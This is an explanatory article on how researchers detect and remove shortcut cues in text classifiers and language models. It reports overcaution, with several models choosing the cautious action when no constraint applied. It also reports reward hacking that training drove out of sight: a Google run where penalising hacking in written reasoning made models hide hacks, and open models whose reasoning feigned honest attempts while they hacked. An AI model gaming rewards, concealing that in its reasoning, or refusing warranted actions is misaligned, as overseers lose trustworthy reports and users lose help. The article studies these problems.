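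### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Planting a shortcut in the training data lets researchers test whether these methods can find it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones, changing about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

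The model was right on 84.1% of positive test reviews with the original names. Inserting the name of the actor from the negative reviews lowered this to 54.3%. On negative reviews, inserting the other actor's name lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. The average drop was 33 percentage points, and it grew to 72 points when 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, so a cue can have a large effect even when it is rare in the training data.

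Eshuijs and colleagues then searched for the parts of the network responsible. In GPT-2, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. The search, known as path patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the actor from the negative reviews, and record the difference between the scores for the two labels.
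2. Replace the name with a random one of the same length and gender, run the model again and store the output of every component.
3. Run the original review once more, but swap in the stored output of a single component.
4. Repeat this for each component. Those that change the score difference most carry the influence of the name.

Across 200 reviews, one attention head in a late layer had the largest effect, and two others had smaller effects. The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the negative label. This information came mainly from feed-forward layers, especially the first.

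To check this account, they copied these components' outputs from reviews with the planted name into reviews with a random name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points for the planted name itself, so the components explain a little over half of the effect on those reviews. Switching off the attention heads also weakened the shortcut.

Eshuijs and colleagues used the same idea to develop a new attribution method. It multiplies the attention an influential head gives a word by how strongly the information at that word favours one label. They compared it with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each in two versions, one with the planted name and one with a random name. A good method should score the planted names higher than the random ones.

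The new method and LIME separated planted names from random ones about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needed only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000. On ordinary reviews, it was better at picking out ratings such as "4/10", another known shortcut.

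Finding the cue is harder in a real search than in this test, because nobody knows in advance which word to look at. The method may also mislead when a model uses the whole sentence. GPT-2 can gather the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, and the method would then attribute the prediction to the full stop.

Results from one kind of shortcut may not carry over to another. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens as shortcuts. Each attribution method's success at finding them depended on the type of shortcut and was highly sensitive to the method's settings.

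When no cue has been planted, attribution can fail to identify a usable candidate cue. In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise clickbait among 2,907 Croatian headlines. The word with the highest average Integrated Gradients score was "cvatu" ("bloom"), at 396, followed by "glumica" ("actress"), at 15. "Friday", "satellite" and the surname Paltrow were further down the list. The team found no coherent pattern in the list. Many words probably occur only once or twice in so few headlines, so a single extreme score could put one at the top. Wang and colleagues' penalty for rare words addresses this problem.

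Simpler methods were more informative. Counting parts of speech showed that determiners were 2.3 times as frequent in clickbait as in other headlines, and pronouns 1.9 times, while proper nouns and numbers were more common in the other headlines. However, these counts describe the headlines and don't show which features a classifier uses.

Anđelić and colleagues collected headlines that language models misclassified under several different prompts. The headlines they wrongly labelled as clickbait were mostly factual ones with exclamation marks, quotation marks, capitals or dramatic words, such as one that began with "Sensation" and reported Bayern's new coach. The clickbait that the models missed was neutral in tone but withheld the key information. Both kinds of error are consistent with the models relying on sensational style to identify clickbait.

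### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Unlike attribution scores, a written rationale explains in plain language why a word mattered, but that explanation may not be the reason the model gave its answer. In the car wash test, Sonar gave the same argument for both answers, so the argument can't be why it chose one over the other.

Researchers can measure this kind of unfaithfulness by adding a cue to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. Suppose adding "recall" to the headlines of 200 articles changes a model's answer from no to yes for 60 of them, and the model mentions the headline in 12 of those 60 explanations. The mention rate is 20%. Some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, so the test also needs a set of unedited articles that the model classifies twice.

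A reasoning trace looks more promising, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. But training can change what the trace reveals. Google found this when a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

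The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

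If the signs of hacking reflect the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each hack. Anyone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer.

Traces can also become unfaithful when training does not penalize mentioning the shortcut. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the original style of reasoning while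 the solutions changed.

### Mentioning a fact without using it

A trace can also mention the fact that should decide the answer, even when that fact has no effect on the answer. This happened often on SaliTrap, a set of impossible plans from Wu and colleagues. Each question contains about six numbers. In one, a shopper wants to buy 280 yuan of goods with 28 amusement park tokens, and asks how much to pay and how much change to expect after a discount.

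Wu and colleagues used language models to expand a set of expert-written examples. Other models checked that the plan in each question was still impossible, that a proper answer had to address this, and that the question sounded natural. A strong model then tried to answer. If it identified the problem and declined, another model rewrote the question to hide the problem better. The final set included only questions that the strong model failed on.

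A judge model sorted the answers by whether and when they identified the problem. GLM-5.1 identified it and declined to carry out the plan in 27.1% of cases. In another 44.0%, it identified the problem early but worked out the plan anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in 13.5% of cases.

Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem. That figure covers only failed answers that mention the problem, and is the share that mentioned it before starting on the numbers. When answers in which the model recognised the problem and declined are included, GLM-5.1 failed about 65% of the time after recognising the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 32%.

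These answers can mislead someone looking for a cue, because a trace that mentions the shop's refusal to take tokens suggests that the model considered it, even though the answer may be the same as if it had not. The numbers in the question are a more likely cue. When a question contained more numbers, models avoided the trap less often, and more often noticed it only after starting to calculate. This held for all four kinds of impossibility in the set, although questions with more numbers may also differ in other ways.

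### Treating a rationale as a hypothesis

Any kind of rationale can be wrong, so rationales should be used to suggest hypotheses to test. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, took this approach to a puzzling attribution result. They trained a simple classifier on 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels and found 30 words that consistently predicted one label or the other, including "Chicago", which predicted that a review was deceptive.

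Highlighting alone confused all eight participants in a study. They tried to work out the reasons for it themselves, often without any basis in how the classifier worked. Qu and colleagues therefore gave the 30 words to four language models and asked what patterns might explain them. One suggestion was that deceptive reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names, while genuine ones mention specific streets and landmarks.

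They tested whether these explanations were right. In one experiment, they gave each language model its explanations, without the 30 words, and asked it to classify the Chicago reviews. Accuracy rose by 2 to 5 percentage points for all four models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 66.9% to 69.6%.

In the same test, two other sets of explanations made Haiku less accurate than no explanation at all. Its accuracy was 59.9% with patterns it suggested from general knowledge, without seeing the predictive words, and 62.7% with patterns it suggested after reading 60 sample reviews. The successful explanations had an advantage, however, because the predictive words came from the same reviews that Qu and colleagues used for the test.

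In a second test, Qu and colleagues turned each suggested pattern into a numerical feature by measuring the probability a language model assigned to a review after an instruction to write one with that pattern. They trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.70 |
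| Suggested patterns | 71.7% | 0.75 |
| Both | 77.9% | 0.75 |

The patterns alone improved F1 but not accuracy, so they were not clearly better than the words. Adding them to the words improved both measures, which suggests that they contain something that carries over between cities. The explanation of "Chicago" also had more direct support, because in a classifier trained on the other three cities, those cities' names were among the strongest signs of a deceptive review.

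This is evidence of a pattern in the reviews, but a classifier that has learned only the word "Chicago" still hasn't learned the broader rule. Testing whether a particular model uses a cue requires changing it, for example with minimal pairs, and checking whether the prediction changes. The pattern may also not extend to deceptive reviews in general. Crowd workers wrote the deceptive reviews for all four cities, so naming the city might be a habit of people inventing reviews for a study.

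## Testing whether the suspected cue drives the prediction

Error counts and rationales can point to a cue, such as "recall" in a headline, without establishing that the model depends on it. Three tests help to settle the question, in increasing order of strength:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect part of the input alone, and see whether it can predict the label.
2. Change the cue, keep the fact that decides the answer, and see whether the prediction moves.
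3. Change the deciding fact, keep the cue, and see whether the prediction follows the fact.

Training on part of the input shows only what a model could learn from the data, while changing the cue or the fact tests the model itself. Changing the fact is the more demanding test, because a model that gives every input the same answer never reacts to a change of cue and would look free of the shortcut.

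### Predicting the label from part of the input

The hypothesis-only classifier that found giveaways such as "nobody" in SNLI is an example of this test. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued for using it as a baseline for inference datasets, since the right label should depend on both sentences.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports a more extreme case from an audit of a widely used corpus of real and fake news. The corpus combines 21,417 articles from Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, and labels each article with a subject. The real articles have two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others. A classifier that saw only the subject field therefore reached an F1 of 1.000 on held-out articles.

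A model that reads only the text can't use that field, so Verma also looked for giveaways in the text. A simple word-based classifier reached an F1 of 0.994 on titles and bodies. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In addition, 19.4% of the test articles occurred word for word in the training data. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered F1 only to 0.981. Titles alone still gave 0.927, and the full text gave 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most influential words from the vocabulary. The remaining signal is house style, such as "said" and the names of weekdays in one class and "video" and "featured image" in the other, and deleting a short list of words would not remove it.

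Verma then trained and tested on different subjects. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 for the best word-based classifier. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had done slightly better on familiar subjects but fell further, from 1.000 to 0.871. On 1,267 political statements from another dataset, LIAR, every classifier did worse than always answering "real", which is right 56.4% of the time. Those statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of that failure.

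Even if one model can predict every label from part of the input, that doesn't prove that a model given the whole input relies on that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting classifier had labeled correctly. They rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one she was riding it through the Sahara.

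A model that looked only at the hypothesis would have got most of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, averaged 73% on them, compared with 91% on the normal test set, so it did use the premise, though less reliably when the hypothesis suggested the wrong label. It was weakest, at 42%, on examples whose label had changed from neutral to implication. Some of the gap may come from disputable labels, since a second annotator mostly, but not always, agreed with the new ones (κ = 0.78).

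A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input classifier does poorly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise as well, and it then solved SNLI examples it had previously got wrong. People who face a "camera" in these captions are usually smiling, so "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis together suggest a contradiction. This shortcut depends on words from both sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them can't find it.

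### Changing the cue and keeping the fact

A *counterfactual edit* changes one thing in an input and keeps the rest. The original and edited inputs form a *minimal pair*. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea from software testing for CheckList, a method and tool for testing language models. In its invariance test, the edit should leave the prediction unchanged, while in its directional expectation test, the edit should move the prediction in a known direction. Neither test needs labelled data, because both compare the model's predictions on the original and edited inputs.

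Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model, as of November 2019, failed 20.8% of these tests, and the four other models failed between 6.4% and 14.8%. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the prediction more positive, but the Google model failed 34.6% of the tests that added one.

Under the assumptions behind the cue-term formula, the size of the change also has a direct interpretation. Two versions of a text with cue values *s* and *s′* have the same content, so subtracting one score from the other removes the content's contribution:

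log-odds with *s* − log-odds with *s′* = λ(*s*) − λ(*s′*)

Matton and colleagues estimate a shortcut's strength by averaging this difference over a batch of unlabelled texts, as a step towards averaging predictions over the edited inputs. In their experiments, they treat a shortcut as weak if the largest average difference between any two cue values is below 0.5, so changing the cue multiplies the odds by less than about 1.65.

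The product-recall classifier's scores show why the average should use log-odds. The table lists them for three articles, each with and without "recall" in the headline.

| Score from the body alone | With "recall" | Without "recall" | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 61.4 points | 3.58 |
| 40% | 84.2% | 12.9% | 71.3 points | 3.58 |
| 80% | 97.0% | 47.1% | 49.9 points | 3.58 |

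The change in probability depends on the body of the article, so the same cue would look weaker in a batch of clear-cut articles. The change in log-odds is always 3.58, the difference between the two cue terms. The edits measure only this difference, not how much of it comes from the word's presence and how much from its absence.

With a real model, the changes will vary from text to text, so the spread matters as well as the mean. A cue that raises some scores and lowers others can determine many predictions even if its mean effect is near zero. A wide spread also suggests that the cue interacts with the content, as "recall" does with faulty brakes. If it does, no single λ describes its influence. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 100 edits is accurate to about ±0.3.

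The result also depends on what replaces the cue. Li and colleagues edited either the distance or the goal in the car wash question and compared how far each edit moved the answer. When the replacements contradicted the original ("100km away from my home" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal), changing the distance moved the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, 38 times as far as changing the goal. With the vaguer replacements "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio was 8. Li and colleagues draw only a qualitative conclusion from these ratios because changing the distance to 100 km is a far more drastic edit than changing the goal to buying a coffee.

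### Headlines about the same event

In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) edited cues in Chinese news headlines to measure the influence of wording. They wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events, based on a card of checked facts. One was neutral, one had a negative verb, one combined emotional wording with an approximate number, one presented the event positively and one restated it in the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales. Each model answered each question five times, for a total of 16,591 valid answers.

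The table gives the average change from the neutral headline and how much the effect on severity shrank when the models also received the article's body.

| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional wording | Severity, positive wording | Reduction with the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
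| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

A loaded headline may be more misleading than a neutral one, so a higher misleadingness rating is not evidence of a shortcut. Severity is a better test because both headlines describe the same event. But a model that sees only the headline has no other evidence about the event, so some reaction to alarming words may be reasonable. Once the body supplies the facts, the headline's tone should hardly matter, and any remaining effect is the clearest evidence that the model over-weights it. If the percentages apply to the emotional headlines, an effect of between 0.16 and 0.35 points remained.

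Twenty people, who gave 600 ratings of headlines about the real events, also rated those with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than the neutral ones. The average difference for the four models was 0.74, although that includes the invented events. Zhou and Zhang consider their human sample too small to show that people and models react equally. They did not report a human comparison for severity or for headlines shown with the article.

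To check whether such wording occurs in practice, the team also coded 63,926 headlines that three outlets published between January and September 2026. Headlines with suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once made up 6.8% of those from the news agency Xinhua, 10.1% from China News Service and 17.2% from the website Jingchu Net. Health news had the largest share, at 25.2%. In 29 pairs of published headlines, one objective and one manipulative, the manipulative one raised severity by 0.19 to 0.54 points, less than the emotional headlines written for the experiment did.

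The experiment can't separate the effects of emotional wording and the approximate number because the two always appeared together. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals that account for repeated ratings of the same event, so the differences between models are uncertain. However, all four models' ratings shifted in the same direction. The shift was also in the same direction for real and invented events, so it's unlikely that the models were just recalling news from their training data.

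The study never changed the event while keeping the wording the same, so we can't tell whether 0.7 points is large or small compared with the difference the models would produce between a minor accident and a serious one.

### Changing the fact and keeping the cue

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset builders also make fact edits to their test examples. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits are small, so that any giveaway words stay in place, but they usually change the right answer. For example, one edit changes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms to the claim that schools should ban them. The argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the original claim but supports the edited one.

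On ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals. One person took about a week to make 1,000 edits, though the time varied a lot between datasets. The editors didn't look at any model's answers while they worked, so that the edits wouldn't target that model's failings.

These researchers also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every example in it right. If each set contains two examples with opposite labels, a model that ignores the edited fact gives both the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. A low score proves that the model does not follow the intended rule, but a high score is weaker evidence that it does, because no contrast set covers every edit that matters.

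### The car wash at different distances

Li and colleagues combined fact edits with a gradual change in the cue. They put the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. They measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" in seven open models. Positive numbers in the table mean that "walk" was more likely.

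| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it drives for coffee | First distance at which it drives to the car wash | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

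The need to bring the car made every model less likely to choose walking. In six of the seven, this effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking over driving by about 130 to 1 when the car wash was 10 metres away. With prompts about a petrol station and a tyre shop included, these six models chose driving for only 9 of 108 prompts, although driving was always correct.

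Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint, the unstated requirement that the car be there, influences the decision but does not determine it. If it did, they argue, the car-wash score would be negative and flat, because distance would no longer matter. Instead, the score fell as distance increased, much as the coffee-shop score did, with a correlation of at least 0.80 for every model and scenario. An additive formula with one term for the cue and another for the relevant fact predicts this pattern.

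The correlation is weak evidence by itself, since any two scores that fall with distance will correlate. A model that understood the problem could also become more certain about driving at 50 kilometres, where there are two reasons to drive. The comparison between models is more convincing. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but the constraint shifted its score by only 2.5, about as much as in Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B did better mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

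These scores describe the answer a model tends to give without writing out any reasoning. Li and colleagues read the probabilities straight after the question, and the answer might be different after reasoning.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

In a broader test, Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with hidden constraints. The models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% when something had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest version to 84.3% with the weakest.

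The models also did worse when a rewrite removed the constraint, averaging 73.9%. They may have learned to prefer the cautious option, but the rewrites differed too much from the originals to be sure. The average difference in length was ten words, and only 4 of the 100 rewrites that the researchers checked were close enough to the originals to count as minimal pairs.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter set, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of questions. Each pair has an Active version, in which a hidden constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit makes that constraint irrelevant. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The team selected the 100 pairs from 141 candidates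 before any model had answered them.

In July 2026, ten models chose between two actions for each question, seven times per question. Here p(Active) and p(Removed) are the shares of answers in which the model chose the cautious action, meaning the one the constraint would require, such as driving. *Selectivity* is how much more often a model gives an answer when the fact that calls for it is present than when it is absent:

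S = p(Active) − p(Removed)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions. The cautious action is wrong in the Removed version, so accuracy there is 1 − p(Removed):

balanced accuracy = [p(Active) + 1 − p(Removed)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in 92% of Active answers and 31% of Removed ones, so S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 100% of Active answers and 18% of Removed ones, so its S is 0.82. The table compares them with other models, the human raters and a constructed model that always gives the cautious answer.

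| | p(Active) | p(Removed) | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.938 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.933 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and the constructed model would both get a perfect score on a test made up only of Active questions. Opus 4.6 was also one of the five models that Wunderlich found answered the car wash question correctly in all ten runs. The Removed questions show that Opus 4.6 does respond to the constraint, but it was too cautious in 19 of the 100 scenarios, though it never missed a constraint that applied. GPT-5.4 was too cautious in 29 scenarios and missed the constraint in 8.

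The amount by which the Active score flatters a model follows from the definitions:

p(Active) − balanced accuracy = [p(Removed) − (1 − p(Active))] / 2

The first term in the brackets is the rate of needless caution and the second is the rate of missed constraints. The Active score is too high when needless caution is the more common mistake, as it was for all ten models. The gap ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.11 for GPT-5.4. It changed the ranking, with Opus 4.6 first on Active questions alone but fourth on pairs. Li and colleagues also used the pairs to test prompt changes, few of which improved selectivity.

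Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human raters' score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which pairs were included in the set. Forced choice between two actions is also simpler than open-ended advice, and the training data for some models may have included the viral car wash question.

The original weakness also remained. In the 16 scenarios where something had to be at the destination, the models chose the right action in 73% of Active answers, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 was right in 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

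Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Li and colleagues added either a clause stating the constraint, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's colour. For the three models with the lowest Active scores, the relevant clause raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one. For the other models, the difference was at most 7 points. Those three models could often apply the constraint once it was stated, so much of their difficulty was in noticing it.

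Among newer models, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and declined on 45.5% of the impossible plans that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, somewhat less often than Claude Opus 4.7. Because every plan in that set is impossible, a model that objected to every request on plausible grounds could score well. Testing whether a model objects only to impossible plans would require a feasible version of each one, such as carrying water in a bucket instead of a slotted spoon.

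### When the grader knows what the question tests

Grading can introduce the same bias as a one-sided test. Developers often use a language model as a judge and tell it what each question is meant to test. To check the effect of this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers that they already knew were right or wrong from the option chosen. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly.

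They then told the judge about the constraint in the Active version, whichever version it was grading. It still correctly graded all 360 answers to questions where the constraint applied. But it correctly graded only 25 of the 120 answers to Removed questions, and it marked 95 of the 96 right answers as wrong. A developer who relied on these grades would have rewarded needless caution. Developers can avoid the problem by reading the chosen option directly or by giving the judge separate instructions for each version of the question.

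## Building targeted training data

Once tests show that a cue drives a model's predictions, developers can use *targeted augmentation*, which means adding training examples written to break the link between that cue and the label. For the product-recall classifier, these could be articles with "recall" in the headline that don't report a product recall, articles that report one without "recall" in the headline, or both. The choice affects how many examples developers need and which errors remain.

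### How many examples to add

In the recall data, the word is in the headlines of 800 of the 1,000 positives and 100 of the 1,000 negatives, so λ is 2.08. The obvious fix is to add negatives with the word. To bring λ to zero, the word has to be as common among negatives as among positives:

(100 + x) / (1,000 + x) = 0.8, so x = 3,500

These additions cut the share of positives to 1,000 in 5,500, or 18%. The word "recall" no longer counts as evidence, but every article now starts from lower odds. An article with "recall" in the headline and a body that alone would justify a score of 20% scores only 5%. The article with a strong body and no "recall" in the headline still scores 47%, because none of the new examples lack the word, so the classifier still misses it at a threshold of 50%.

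Adding both kinds of counterexample takes fewer articles. Adding 700 negatives that contain the word and 700 positives that lack it gives each label 800 articles with the word and 900 without. That brings λ to zero and keeps the labels balanced.

A third option is to copy every article and flip the cue, adding "recall" to the headline or removing it while leaving the body and label unchanged. This takes 2,000 copies, but it pairs every body with both kinds of headline, whereas the 1,400 counterexamples balance only the totals. If the new negatives are all about elections, "recall" will still be strong evidence in an article that mentions faulty brakes.

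All of these options aim for a λ of zero, although the word is still informative in use, where it appears in 60% of positives and 30% of negatives. Matching those rates takes fewer additions:

800 / (1,000 + x) = 0.6, so x ≈ 333 positives without the word

(100 + y) / (1,000 + y) = 0.3, so y ≈ 286 negatives with the word

| Added examples | Number | λ for "recall" | Share of positives | Weak body, "recall" in headline | Strong body, no "recall" |
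|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.08 | 50% | 67% | 47% |
| Negatives with the word | 3,500 | 0 | 18% | 5% | 47% |
| Negatives with it, positives without | 1,400 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Cue-flipped copy of every article | 2,000 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Enough to match the rates in use | 619 | 0.69 | 51% | 34% | 70% |

The correct scores in use are 33% and 70%, so the smallest addition gives the best result, provided the measured rates hold.

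These figures are for an ideal learner that estimates every frequency exactly. A real model may change its behaviour after far fewer examples, or keep relying on the word because of what it learned in earlier training. It may also recognise the added articles by their style and ignore the word only in articles written in that style. The counts are therefore a starting point, and the developer has to measure the word's effect again after training.

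Reweighting existing examples avoids the need for new ones. In the recall data, each of the 100 negatives with the word would count 4.5 times and each of the 800 positives with it about 0.56 times. On three datasets, *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found that instance weighting reduced discrimination about as well as methods that manipulate the data. But the 100 negative articles then carry much of the weight, so anything else they have in common also gains influence.

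### Counterexamples from existing text

Naturally occurring counterexamples can read just like the texts the model will process in use, but they are often scarce, which is why the model learned the shortcut. If 10% of negatives have "recall" in the headline, finding 700 of them by random sampling means going through about 7,000 negatives. A keyword search is quicker, but it might return hundreds of reports about the same election.

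An early example of this approach is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which examines a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the word was roughly 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, which gives a λ of about 2.5.

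Harmless comments containing identity terms were rare, so the team added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. They labelled 1,000 of the passages to check this, and 99.5% were non-toxic. For each identity term that was heavily overrepresented in toxic comments, they added enough passages to make its share of toxic examples match that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

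This took 4,620 passages. Because the identity terms were rare, these passages hardly changed the overall balance, unlike the 3,500 negatives in the recall example. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic before, about 9.3% were afterwards.

Dixon and colleagues tested the resulting model on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. For each identity term, they measured how far the false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29% after the targeted additions. It rose by 5% in a control model trained with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, so the reduction came from the choice of passages. The targeted additions barely changed performance on ordinary comments.

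Most of the unevenness remained, however. The additions also introduced a new pattern, since every added passage was encyclopedic prose labelled as harmless. A model could learn that identity terms are harmless only in that style. The improvement on the template sentences, which are written in the first person or as blunt statements, suggests that the model learned more than this.

### Templates and human edits

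Templates take little effort because a few dozen sentence patterns and a list of terms can produce thousands of examples. The pattern determines the label, so most of the checking consists of reviewing each pattern once. Dixon and colleagues used templates only for testing. In training, the repetitive wording of templates can become a cue, as it did for the OLMo-2 models that came to associate a grammatical template with a subject area. Using each pattern with both labels, and both with and without the original cue, reduces this risk.

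Human editors can produce more varied examples by making fact edits, as they do for contrast sets. In the recall data, an editor would rewrite the body of each article so that its label flips, and leave the headline unchanged. Adding 2,000 edited articles to the originals gives each label 900 articles with the word and 1,100 without, so λ is zero. The edited articles alone would have a λ of −2.08, because the word appears mostly with the opposite label in them.

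In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset. An edit took about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence. Workers received $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and the project cost $10,778 in total. At those rates, 2,000 edits with three checks each would cost $2,200, though news articles may take longer to edit.

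The researchers read every edited review themselves, which took four weeks, and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three other workers judged each new label, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the pairs.

When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by an average of 25.5%, and by less for long reviews. Still, editors shared some habits, such as putting praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changing a rating from 3 stars to 8. A model could learn these habits as new cues.

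Kaushik and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the original reviews, the edited reviews or both.

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The model trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, as one would expect if the edits had reversed the links between cues and labels. The editors' habits may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, edited examples work better alongside the originals than in place of them.

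### Examples written by a model

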